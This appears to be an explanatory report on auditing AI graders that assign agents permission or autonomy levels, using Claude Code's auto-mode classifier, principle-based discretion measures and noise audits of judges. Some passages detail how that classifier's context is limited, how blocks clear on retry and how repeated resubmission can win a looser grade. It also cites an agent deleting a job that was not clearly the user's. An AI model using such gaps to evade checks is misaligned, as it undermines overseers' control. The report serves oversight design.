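# Auditing discretionary graded decisions by AI systems, such as granting expanded permissions or autonomy

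## What is a discretionary graded decision, and how do AI systems make one?

A discretionary graded decision is a choice of a level on an ordered scale when no rule settles which level to choose. A judge makes one when setting the length of a sentence, as does a loan officer setting a customer's credit limit. The law or the bank's policy rules out some levels, and the decision-maker chooses from the range that remains. Auditing such decisions means checking, usually with records and repeated tests, whether the chosen levels are defensible.

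AI systems now make decisions of this kind about other software. An agent, in this setting, is a program built around an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages, and querying databases. Increasingly, another AI model decides which of those actions the agent may take and how closely a person should watch it. Speed is a large part of the reason. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), an agent's task already arrives as machine-readable text, so a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can choose permissions for each task in milliseconds. Human staff working through a queue of access tickets could not tailor permissions to every task.

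### Where the rules stop

The simplest way to control access is a fixed rule. A table lists who may do what to which file, and a program looks up the answer. Looking up the same entry twice gives the same result, and anyone who disputes the result can read the table.

Discretion is the latitude a decision-maker has when rules conflict, do not cover the case or need weighing. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea from legal theory to the people and models that judge which of two AI answers is better. It uses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which either apply or do not, and principles, which have weights and compete with one another. "Avoid harm" and "respect free speech" are principles, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that neither includes directions for weighing it against the other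 in a borderline case. Permission policies have the same gap. "Help the user finish the job" and "leave other people's data alone" are both sensible, but they conflict when an agent asks to delete a folder with no recorded owner.

The comparison with courts has limits. Precedents build up one case at a time, which leaves room for appeal and correction, and one judge's strange habit affects only one courtroom. But Buyl and colleagues note that an algorithm can repeat its way of using discretion across millions of interactions as soon as a company deploys it.

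A single system can combine fixed rules with discretion. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes a design for company agents that starts with a table of the most permissions each department's agents may ever hold. The limit is the same for an engineering agent summarising a project's introductory notes and one debugging a live failure. Next, a classifier reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. The system withholds the others even where the table would allow them, and it requires more confidence to grant a risky permission, such as sending email outside the company, than a harmless one. Finally, a fixed filter removes dangerous combinations, such as database access together with outside email. An auditor can check the table and the filter by reading them. The classifier is harder to check because no company policy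 lists the permissions needed for a task like "find out why last night's payments failed".

In this report, "discretionary" refers to judgment by whoever or whatever makes the decision. The word has a different meaning in "discretionary access control", an older term from computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes this as a system in which the owner of a file or other object decides who may use it. The software only enforces the owner's choice.

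### A scale from 0 to 4

Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles to the levels now used for self-driving cars. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On this view, autonomy is a design decision separate from ability, so a very capable agent can have a low level of autonomy if its designers make it ask before every step.

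Now take a company that runs many software agents and has an AI assign an autonomy level to each request they make:

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the AI refuses the request |
| 1 | Draft the action, which a person then carries out |
| 2 | Act once a person has approved |
| 3 | Act at once, with a person checking the record afterwards |
| 4 | Act without review |

One of the agents asks to delete forty old database snapshots (saved copies of a database) to free storage before a software release. Company policy lets agents clean up after their own projects and tells them to be careful with shared data. Some of the snapshots may belong to another team. Level 4 looks reckless and level 0 would delay the release for little benefit, but a sensible person could argue for 1, 2 or perhaps 3. The decision is discretionary because the policy does not settle it, and graded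 because the answer is a level.

The numbers only rank the levels. Going from 3 to 4 removes the last human check, while going from 0 to 1 only lets the agent write a draft, so an average level of 2.5 over a month of requests means very little by itself.

To count an AI's mistakes, an auditor compares its grades with reference grades. A reference grade is the grade treated as correct, along with a record of who set it and how. If three of the company's senior engineers agree that the snapshot request deserves a 2, that is its reference grade. An AI that answers 3 or 4 has over-granted, and one that answers 0 or 1 has under-granted. The reference grade is itself somebody's judgment. Noyan had a language model label the permissions each task needed, then had one expert relabel a sample without seeing the model's labels and review every disagreement afterward. Some of the errors were the expert's.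 Noyan acknowledges that one person checking their own work is a weak basis for a reference grade, but the procedure is on record and others can repeat it.

An auditor also has to specify whose decisions the audit covers. A configuration is one version of an AI decision-maker, consisting of the model, its instructions, its settings and the information it receives. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, lists what can change in an agent while its name and credentials stay the same, including the model, the prompt, the tools and the stored memory. Shajari concludes that an agent's old authority should not automatically survive such a change. The same caution applies to the AI that grants the authority. If a company rewrites its grading AI's instructions in March, the audit covers two configurations, and the good results from February came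 from the first.

A single scale of authority loses information because some grants of authority can't be ranked against each other. Shajari treats one grant as no wider than another only if the second permits every request that the first permits. By this test, an agent that may now spend more money but contact fewer people has neither gained nor lost authority overall. Graders using a scale from 0 to 4 must still rate its new authority as higher than, lower than or equal to the old, and this will cause some of their disagreement.

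### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It reads and edits files on a programmer's computer, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and accesses the network. It originally asked the user before most actions that changed anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a design post from March 2026, explains that people tire of these prompts and stop reading what they approve. Auto mode therefore hands the approvals to a second model, called the classifier.

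Most actions in Claude Code never reach a discretionary decision. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* sets out a fixed order of steps, and the first step that matches an action decides what happens to it. Rules that the user or the user's organisation wrote in advance come first, and they allow an action, refuse it or force a prompt. Claude Code then allows tools on a built-in list that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder without a check, because programmers can review them later through version control, which keeps a history of every change. This does not apply to a few protected locations, including the agent's own configuration.

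Many users have set an advance rule that lets Claude Code run any Python command. Since a Python command can do nearly anything, this rule would let the most dangerous actions bypass the classifier. Claude Code therefore suspends such broad rules while auto mode is on, but keeps narrow ones, like permission to run a project's tests. In its configuration guide, Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive argument through unchecked, and it offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier. An auditor who collects only the classifier's verdicts will miss any actions that advance rules allowed.

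Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and the launch of helper agents. Anthropic describes a two-stage design. In the first stage, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and answers with a single token, yes or no, whether to block the action. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the same model gets the same input with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason before deciding. This second stage is meant to allow harmless actions that the first stopped. Because the model is asked to reason only in the second stage, an action cleared in the first leaves no reasoning to inspect later.

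By design, the classifier receives only the user's messages, the agent's actions apart from simple lookups, and the project's standing instructions to the agent. It does not get the agent's own prose, because a line like "the user approved this earlier" could lead it to allow an action it should block. It also doesn't normally get the results of the agent's actions, since a web page or file might contain planted instructions. A separate scanner checks those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. These limits mean the classifier can lack relevant context. If the agent cancels a job called abc123 that the user never named, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

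According to the documentation, the classifier blocks an agent's request to delete a folder if the agent refers to the folder by a variable whose value came from an earlier command's output, because the classifier never received that output. If the agent tries again with the full path written out, that block clears, though other deletion rules may still apply. The information a decision-maker receives therefore counts as part of its configuration, since the classifier can decide differently about the same folder only because of what it could read.

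The rules it applies are written in ordinary English rather than as patterns for a program to match. The default list blocks actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security (by switching off logging, for instance), involve trusting unknown code or services, or skip review and affect other people's work. Some narrow exceptions allow actions such as installing software already listed as a requirement of the project. A third set of entries describes the environment by listing which repositories, storage and internal services count as the user's own. Initially, this includes only the working folder and the remote copies of the repository set up for it.

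When several of these bear on one action, Anthropic ranks them. Hard blocks always hold, and the built-in one concerns sending data out. Soft blocks come next, but a listed exception can override them, as can a user message that directly and specifically describes the action the agent is about to take. For example, a user can authorise a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history of a project, by writing "Force-push this branch" but not by writing "Clean up the repo".

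Much of the classifier's discretion is in that last test. The order of precedence is fixed, but the classifier has to judge whether the user's words authorise a particular deletion. Anthropic instructs it to judge conservatively, treating anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, and "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. In one case from the company's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, since the job might have been someone else's. A user who had only one job running would probably find the block annoying, and it is hard to write a rule in advance that suits both situations.

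Users can also narrow what they have allowed. If someone writes "don't push until I've looked", Anthropic has the classifier block every push until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. But Claude Code does not store the restriction as a rule, so the classifier has to find it in the conversation each time. When a long conversation is compressed to save space, the user's sentence can be lost, and the restriction then no longer applies.

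When an action is blocked, Claude Code tells the agent that the action is not allowed and lets it look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total count continues through the session and resets only when it reaches twenty. So whether a person sees a given request depends partly on what happened just before it, which in this case the designers intended.

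Auto mode began as an option, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in it from 14 August. According to the December 2026 version of the documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code versions 2.1.283 and later start in auto mode by default in interactive terminal sessions and the VS Code editor. Earlier versions do so only on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Users can choose another mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

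The defaults have also changed. Before version 2.1.203, the classifier blocked any direct push to a repository's default branch, the main line of a project's code. It now allows pushes to nearly every branch unless their content breaks another rule. An auditor who pooled records from before and after the change would find identical pushes blocked in some cases and allowed in others, even if each version had applied its own rules correctly.

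The classifier can only allow or block an action, but the system around it is graded. On the scale from 0 to 4, a blocked action sits at 0, one that triggers a prompt at 2, an edit in the project folder at about 3 (the programmer can look at it afterwards), and a command that the classifier clears at 4. The modes add another layer of grading. They run from manual mode, where the agent can do little beyond reading files without asking, to one that skips nearly all checks. The user or an administrator sets the mode, and the agent cannot change it in response to a request in chat. The modes cannot all be ranked from narrower to wider, however. Plan mode forbids edits to the code but can let the classifier approve shell commands, and the mode for accepting edits does roughly the reverse, so neither is wider than the other in Shajari's sense.

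### Four faults

An audit of decisions like these looks for four kinds of fault, and the request to delete forty snapshots can show each of them.

Inconsistency is the most familiar problem. The agent submits the request and gets a 3. An hour later, it submits the same text to the same configuration, with nothing changed in the company or the database, and gets a 1. The auditor can tell that at least one of those answers is hard to defend, even without knowing which.

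An order effect is a change in a decision caused by what was decided or shown before it rather than by the case itself. Suppose the snapshot request gets a 2 when it comes first in the day, but a 3 when it comes right after ten harmless requests that all got a 4. The earlier requests don't make the snapshots any safer, so the higher grade is an order effect.

Drift is a change over time in the standard applied to the same kind of case. For example, an AI might give requests to delete old snapshots a 2 in January and a 3 by June, even though nobody decided to relax the policy. The answers within each month may agree perfectly, so a test that only repeats cases within a week would not detect the change.

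Error is disagreement with the reference grade. If the engineers settled on 2 and the AI always answers 4, regardless of the date or what came before, its answers are entirely consistent but two levels too high. A test that only compares the AI's answers with one another cannot detect this error.

For checks that only allow or block, people usually report error as two rates, whose names cause confusion. The false-negative rate is the share of actions the check should block that it allows. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Anthropic uses the terms this way and has measured both rates for auto mode. It has since compared the classifier with human approvers. In this usage, a "positive" is a decision to block. But someone building a classifier to predict which permissions a task needs may well treat a granted permission as the positive, so an unnecessary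 grant would be a false positive instead of a false negative. Noyan avoids the problem by writing "overshoot" and "undershoot".

An error rate also depends on its denominator. In a hypothetical example, a check reviews 1,000 actions, 10 of which it should block. It allows 2 of those 10 and blocks 50 acceptable actions. Its false-negative rate is 2 in 10, or 20%, and its false-positive rate is 50 in 990, or about 5%. Of the 942 actions it allowed, 2 were bad, or about 0.2%. A vendor and a critic would probably quote different figures for these same results.

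On a scale with five levels, neither error rate is defined until someone chooses a cutoff. If the company counts 3 and 4 as "allowed" and everything lower as "blocked", a request that deserved a 2 and got a 3 is a false negative. But giving a 4 to a request that deserved a 3 doesn't count as an error, even though the AI has removed the only person who would have reviewed it.

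## When is a difference between two decisions a fault, and when is it legitimate discretion?

Suppose two of the company's engineers grade the request to delete forty snapshots. One gives it a 2, because somebody should look at the list before anything is deleted. The other gives it a 3, because a second backup survives for a week and a person can check the record afterwards. Neither engineer has broken a rule or misread the request. An auditor who counts every disagreement as an error would have to mark one of them wrong without being able to cite a broken rule. Excusing every disagreement would also be a mistake, because the auditor could then never fault any grader, even one that picks levels at random.

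### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a similar problem in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely won't help. Whoever wrote the rule had not thought about toy cars, and so had never decided how much quiet to give up for the children's sake. Hart thinks whoever applies the rule therefore has to make a choice, though it can be a reasoned one, based on whether the toy car resembles the clear cases in ways that matter.

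Hart also discusses a graded decision, in which a legislature tells an industry to charge a "fair rate" and leaves an official body to work out the details. Some rates are so high that they would exploit the public, and others are too low to keep anyone in business. Hart sees no uniquely correct rate between these extremes, only reasonable compromises between conflicting interests. The snapshot request looks much the same, with 0 and 4 as the extremes.

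Oxford Law Blogs (2024) calls this the no-right-answer thesis and contrasts it with Dworkin's view that even hard cases have a right answer. Dworkin (1967) began his attack on the thesis in *The Model of Rules*. According to the encyclopedia article *Legal Positivism*, his objection starts from Hart's own view that judges may not decide hard cases on a whim and must rely on standards they can defend. Hart held that these standards come from outside the law. Dworkin replied that they include principles that already belong to the law and bind the judge. A judge who weighs them badly has therefore made a mistake, even though no rule dictated the result.

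Hart and Dworkin disagree partly over what "discretion" means. Dworkin took Hart to mean strong discretion, in which the standards set by the relevant authority do not bind the decision-maker. A grading AI told to "choose any level from 1 to 3" would have strong discretion within that range, whereas one told to "choose the level that fits the risk" would have to use judgment to meet a standard. Hart's essay *Discretion*, written in 1956 and published in 2013, suggests that he meant something more constrained. Shaw's commentary, *H.L.A. Hart's Lost Essay*, summarises the essay's position as a middle ground between arbitrary choice and applying a definite rule.

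The two views suggest different reference grades. An auditor who agrees with Hart could record a range, such as "2 or 3", and count only answers outside it as errors. One who agrees with Dworkin would keep looking for a single correct grade and assume that one of the two grades is a mistake, perhaps without being able to prove which. A range seems fairer when informed people still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, but it would hide a drift from 2 to 3 because neither grade counts as an error.

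### Three ways principles can bear on a choice

Buyl and colleagues offer a way to sort disagreements without first settling that argument. They designed it for annotators, the people or models who judge AI answers, but it works equally well for comparing two possible levels for one request.

The auditor starts with a list of principles and asks, for each one separately, which of the two options follows it better. The score is +1 for one option, −1 for the other and 0 if the principle does not separate them. Every pair of options then falls into one of three cases:

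- Consensus: at least one principle favours an option, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour opposite options.
- Indifference: no principle favours either option.

Suppose the company gives its agents two principles, "don't hold up work" and "protect data that may belong to others". The snapshot request can produce any of the three cases, depending on which levels the auditor compares.

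| Levels compared | Don't hold up work | Protect others' data | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Favours 1, since a person can run the draft | Favours neither, since the agent deletes nothing | Consensus for 1 |
| 2 and 4 | Favours 4, since nobody waits for approval | Favours 2, since a person sees the list first | Conflict |
| 1 and 2 | Favours neither, since a person spends a minute either way | Favours neither, since a person sees the list first | Indifference |

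A grader that picks 0 over 1 has gone against all of the company's written principles, so an auditor can call this difference a fault. Picking 4 over 2 puts speed ahead of caution. The principles don't settle which should come first, though the company may well want to know that its AI is favoring speed. Grades 1 and 2 do equally well on both principles, so the principles can't explain a disagreement between those two grades.

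New facts can move a pair of decisions from one case to another. If a database lookup shows that all forty snapshots belong to the agent's own project, the principle about other people's data is no longer a reason to choose 2 over 4, and the conflict becomes a consensus for 4.

Writing better principles does not easily remove the need for discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer cases that no principle covers, but will probably create more conflict between principles. Dropping controversial principles, or making them more specific, reduces conflict but can leave more cases uncovered.

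### Four measures of discretion

After sorting the pairs, Buyl and colleagues define four measures of how an annotator uses discretion. In the formulas below, A is the annotator's choice, and P and Q are the scores of two principles. Each is +1, −1 or 0. A × P is +1 if the annotator sides with the first principle and −1 if they go against it.

Discretion arbitrariness (DA) is the rate at which an annotator goes against a consensus:

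DA = Pr(A × P = −1 for at least one principle P, given consensus and A ≠ 0)

If a grading AI is given 50 consensus pairs and chooses against the principles in 5 of them, its arbitrariness is 10%. Pairs where it declines to choose don't count.

Principle supremacy (PS) is the rate at which one principle beats another when they conflict:

PS(P over Q) = Pr(A × P = 1, given P × Q = −1 and A ≠ 0)

If caution and speed conflict in 40 pairs and the AI sides with caution in 30, caution has a supremacy of 75% over speed. A principle that always prevails over every other principle is absolute, like the European ban on torture.

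Principle priority turns these head-to-head results into one number for each principle, much as chess ratings do for players. Each principle receives a weight w, and a fitting procedure chooses the weights so that, across all the pairs of principles, the following holds as closely as possible:

σ(w(P) − w(Q)) ≈ PS(P over Q), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Frequent conflicts count for more in the fit. A gap of 1.1 between two weights means the higher-weighted principle wins about 75% of the time. Principles that always win or always lose go to the top or bottom of the ranking.

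Discretion discrepancy (DD) compares the rankings of two annotators. Leaving aside a correction for ties, it is:

DD = pairs of principles ranked in opposite order ÷ all pairs of principles

Twenty-one principles form 210 pairs, so two annotators who order 42 of those pairs differently have a discrepancy of 20%. Identical rankings give 0%, reversed rankings give 100%, and unrelated rankings should give about 50%.

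Arbitrariness is the only one of these measures meant to identify faults. The others describe an annotator's priorities, and they can be ambiguous. A supremacy of 50% could come from an AI that weighs caution against speed carefully in each case, or from one that chooses at random. To tell these apart, an auditor has to measure noise by giving the AI the same requests again.

### Results from two datasets

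Buyl and colleagues applied the measures to two public collections of human judgments about chatbot answers, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2,354 test pairs) and PKU-SafeRLHF (16,422). The 21 principles came from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project on aligning a model with public input, and included "avoid harm", "be helpful" and "protect free speech".

The method needs an oracle, a judge assumed to always be able to tell which response follows a principle better. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the oracle. It considered each principle separately and could answer that neither response followed the principle better. The researchers also swapped the order of the responses and excluded the cases where this changed the verdict (0.7% in HH-RLHF and 3% in PKU-SafeRLHF).

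Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. Taken alone, each principle failed to separate the two answers more than half the time. Arbitrariness varied widely:

| Annotator | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward models | 21.0% to 22.9% | 13.1% to 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
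| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.0% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 66.1% | 48.2% |

Reward models learn to score answers as human annotators would, so their figures are unsurprisingly close to the human ones. The language models in the table are all old, so the figures are more useful for showing how the method behaves than for judging current systems.

A coin toss would score about 50%. Llama-3 scored worse, at 66.1%, which suggests that it consistently chose something the principles count against, or that the prompt did not work properly on such a small model. Mistral-7B scored 8% on one dataset and almost 59% on the other. An arbitrariness score therefore depends on the cases as well as the annotator, and a permission grader's score on file deletions may be a poor guide to how it handles payments.

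The PKU dataset provides a baseline for the discrepancy figures, because its human annotators judged separately which answer was better overall, which was more helpful, and which was safer. The ranking of principles behind the "more helpful" labels differed from the overall ranking by 25.6%, and the one behind the "safer" labels by 32.1%. GPT-4o differed from the overall human ranking by 25.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22.2%. Asking people a different question therefore changed the ranking about as much as replacing them with a model. On HH-RLHF, the same two models differed more from the humans, by about 35% and 37%.

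### The trouble with the oracle

GPT-4o's score of under 1% is very weak evidence about its judgment, because GPT-4o also decided what each principle favoured. The score mostly measures how often the model agrees with itself. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this, and also accept that deciding whether an answer follows a single principle like "reject cruelty" can itself require discretion.

The problem affects the other rows too. If human annotators never went against a principle, but the oracle got the direction of one consensus in five wrong, the humans would still score 20%. The real figure of 28.9% combines human lapses and oracle mistakes in unknown proportions, and swapping the order of the answers removes only one kind of oracle mistake.

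"Arbitrary" may also be an unfair word for what the humans did. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, and the 21 used in the study came from a different project. Since one principle is enough for a consensus if no other opposes it, an annotator who preferred an answer because it was better written could count as arbitrary for going against "avoid professional advice". A company that gives its graders a written policy has more reason to call a decision arbitrary, because it can at least expect them to follow the policy.

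The oracle's task is also easier when the questions are narrow. Buyl and colleagues argue that it takes less discretion to apply "don't help with illegal activity" than to say which of two answers is safer. It takes almost no discretion to answer "Which of these levels lets the agent delete a file before anyone has seen the list?" Whether an hour's wait counts as holding up work is more debatable. An auditor could have two people and a model from another developer answer these questions independently, and count a consensus only where all three agree. This would leave fewer cases to score, but a grader's decision that contradicted a consensus would be harder to defend as legitimate discretion.

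In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi interprets the same results through hermeneutics, the study of how people interpret texts. Razeghi treats arbitrariness as a sign that annotators have misread or ignored the text that should constrain them. This seems too harsh on annotators who may never have had that text. Razeghi is more convincing about conflict and indifference. A label that records only which answer was better doesn't show how the annotator weighed the principles, so a system can appear to follow its published principles when the annotators made the real decisions. Razeghi proposes logging why one principle took priority over another, as a judge does in a written opinion.

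Reasons would help in a permission audit because an auditor can check "2, because eleven of the snapshots have no recorded owner" against the database, but not a bare 2. But a model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision, so the logged reason is better evidence about the facts the model cited than about why it chose the grade.

Razeghi also objects to testing models on ready-made pairs of answers. In use, a model writes its own answer, and it may ask a question or offer something narrower than the user wanted. Let P be the distribution of prompts and answers in use, Q the distribution in the test set, and L the largest possible loss from a bad answer. Assuming the prompts are the same in both, the average losses can differ by as much as:

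2 × L × TV(P, Q)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. Suppose a grading AI responds to a third of real requests by asking "Whose snapshots are these?", but in the test it must choose between 2 and 4. The distance is then at least a third, and the test doesn't measure how well the AI handles those requests. The objection is weaker for an AI that can only answer with a number from 0 to 4, as long as the auditor lets it choose its own level.

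### When the fault is in the rules

Some differences that look like bad judgment come from the categories the decision-maker has to use. Noyan's *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* gives an example from its tests of classifiers for the 15-permission design. With the recommended settings, one permission, database_read, accounted for 25% of the best classifier's unnecessary grants, or 34% when weighted by risk.

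Noyan blames the label, which covers reading from any database, whether the contents are harmless or highly sensitive. The classifier must therefore grant both kinds of access or neither. A more capable model could not fix this, because it would still have no way to express the difference. Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park raises a similar problem, since it is unclear whether "vehicle" includes a toy car. But a company can split a permission in two more easily than a legislature can anticipate every case.

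An experiment with another permission, sending email outside the company, supports the idea that restructuring a decision can do more than tuning the classifier. At the start, precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the permissions) was 0.915, and 21% of tasks were missing something they required. Applying one strict confidence threshold to every permission raised precision to 0.941 but also raised the share of tasks missing something to 27%. When Noyan instead used a fixed list of approved cases to decide the email permission, precision reached 0.940 and that share fell to 18%.

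Noyan proposes splitting database_read into low-sensitivity and high-sensitivity versions, but has not yet tested the split. The evidence so far comes from 100 test tasks at a fictional company. Some of the errors involved permissions that were rare in the dataset, and more examples might fix those. A broad label explains why granting unnecessary database access is dangerous, but it doesn't explain as well why the classifier grants that access for a task that needs no database.

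Still, if two different models and an experienced engineer disagree about one permission but agree on most others, the company should probably rewrite that permission before replacing any of the graders.

### Equal treatment and flexibility

The case for consistency rests on the idea that like cases deserve like treatment, which Buyl and colleagues describe as central to Hart's analysis. If one team's agent can delete its snapshots at once and another's has to wait overnight on the same facts, the second team has a fair complaint, even if both grades were defensible on their own. Inconsistency also rewards persistence. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of getting a 4 each time it submits a request, it has about a 41% chance of getting at least one 4 in five tries.

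The case for flexibility is that nobody can foresee every request. Hart used "formalism" for the vice of fixing a rule's meaning in advance and applying it whatever the consequences. A company that gave every deletion a 2 would be consistent, but its staff would have to approve even the removal of temporary files. Hart thought all legal systems compromise between rules people can safely apply themselves and questions left open for an informed decision later. Sentencing guidelines are one such compromise, because they narrow a judge's choice without always removing it.

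Consistency and flexibility conflict less often than they seem to. Flexibility lets a system respond to differences between cases, so it doesn't justify giving the same request a 3 one time and a 1 the next.

The difficult disputes are about cases that are similar but not identical. A request to delete forty snapshots may deserve a lower permission level on a Friday evening, when nobody is around to restore them, than on a Monday morning. Treating the two requests differently for that reason is a good use of discretion, provided the grader applies the same reason the following Friday. Giving the lower level only because a request says "purge" instead of "delete" is much harder to defend.

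Disagreement between people can also be informative when disagreement between runs of one model usually isn't. Buyl and colleagues argue that people's different backgrounds produce meaningful variation in how they use discretion, whereas a model's apparent values depend on its developers' choices of data and training. If three engineers grade the snapshot request 2, 2 and 3, the company can ask them why, and may discover that its policy doesn't assign responsibility for snapshots without an owner.

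## How consistent is the AI when the same case is put to it again?

The easiest way to test a grader's consistency is to give it a request it has already graded and see whether its answer changes. Researchers did this with judges, pathologists and software developers long before they did it with AI. A common version is the noise audit, in which several people judge the same cases independently and the auditor measures how much their answers differ.

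### Noise audits of people

In the book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments of the same thing. An extract in Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021) describes US asylum cases allotted to judges at random, where one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The same person's judgments also vary. When software developers estimated the time needed for the same task on two separate days, each developer's two estimates differed by 71% on average.

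In *Noise*, a magazine article that preceded the book, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) describe how they audited two financial firms. Managers at each firm wrote a few realistic case files. Employees put a dollar amount on two to four of these cases, as they would in their normal work. This took about half a day, and they all did it on the same day so that word could not spread. The researchers did not tell them the study was about reliability. About 70 people took part at one firm and 50 at the other.

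For each case, the researchers took every pair of employees and divided the difference between their two figures by the average of the two. If one person says $600 and another says $1,000, the difference is $400 and the average is $800, so the pair scores 50%. Executives at the firms had expected 5% to 10%, but the average was 48% at the first firm and 60% at the second. People with five or more years in the job scored about the same, at 46% and 62%.

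An audit of an insurance company gave similar results. *How noisy is your company*, published in strategy+business, reports that the median difference between the prices underwriters set for identical policies was 55%. Among claims adjusters, who decide how much the insurer pays out, it was 43%. In a survey of 828 senior executives from various industries, the median estimate of how much expert judgments would vary was 10%.

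None of these audits required knowing the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at a shooting target with the bull's-eye erased, where widely scattered shots still show that something is wrong. This is useful for auditing permissions because a company rarely learns whether granting a request it refused would have done harm.

The percentage score does not work on a scale from 0 to 4. Grades of 1 and 2 would differ by 67% and grades of 3 and 4 by only 29%, even though the step from 3 to 4 removes the last human check.

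### Sentencing the same offender

Sentencing research adds something that the business audits leave out, a breakdown of where the disagreement comes from. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, report interviews with 264 US federal trial judges, held in the autumn of 1979. Each judge sentenced 16 invented offenders. A card for each one listed seven facts, including the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and criminal record, and the amount of money involved. The researchers combined the facts so that they could estimate the effect of each one separately. Their analysis, which covers 208 of the judges, divides the variation in sentences like this:

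| Source of variation | Prison time | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Judge's general severity | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Interactions | 34% | 44% | 58% |

An interaction means that the effect of one thing depends on another. Most of the interactions here were between a judge and a fact. One judge might be tougher than colleagues on robbery but easier on fraud. For prison time, these judge-by-fact interactions made up 22.8 of the 34 points. Together with the 21 points for general severity, they explained about 44% of the variation, nearly as much as the facts of the case.

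The judges also disagreed about the purpose of the sentences. When interviewers asked for the main goal of a sentence, such as deterrence or rehabilitation, a majority of the judges named the same goal in only three of the 16 cases. Buyl and colleagues measured similar differences in priorities among annotators.

An earlier experiment, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), found even less of a divide between harsh and lenient judges. Fifty federal judges in and around New York sentenced defendants in 20 real cases, working from identical reports. In one case the sentences ran from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether to imprison the defendant.

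The researchers then ranked the judges by severity in 13 of the cases. On average, 29 of the 50 judges ranked near the middle, but 26 of those 29 had given one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten most lenient in another. Removing the few judges who were always harsh or always lenient would have left most of the disagreement.

### Bias, noise and three kinds of noise

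The noise framework rests on a standard equation from statistics. For a single request:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here, bias is the average grade minus the reference grade, and noise is the standard deviation of the grades around their own average. The auditor works this out for each request and then averages over the requests. Noise also divides into parts:

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

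Each part has a counterpart in AI:

| Part | Among judges | Among AI graders |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | One judge is harsher than others overall | One configuration gives higher grades overall |
| Pattern noise | One judge is tougher on fraud, another on robbery | Two configurations differ about particular requests |
| Occasion noise | A judge gives the same case a different sentence on another day | A configuration gives the same text a different grade when rerun |

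Suppose the company's teams use three configurations of its grading AI, and each grades the same four requests once:

| Configuration | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

To find the total noise, the auditor compares each grade with the average for its request. Four of the 12 grades are one level away from that average, and the other eight match it. The squared differences add up to 4, so the total noise is 4 ÷ 12 = 0.333.

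Level noise is calculated from the averages in the last column. A's average equals the overall average of 2.5, B's is half a level higher and C's is half a level lower. The squared differences are 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.167.

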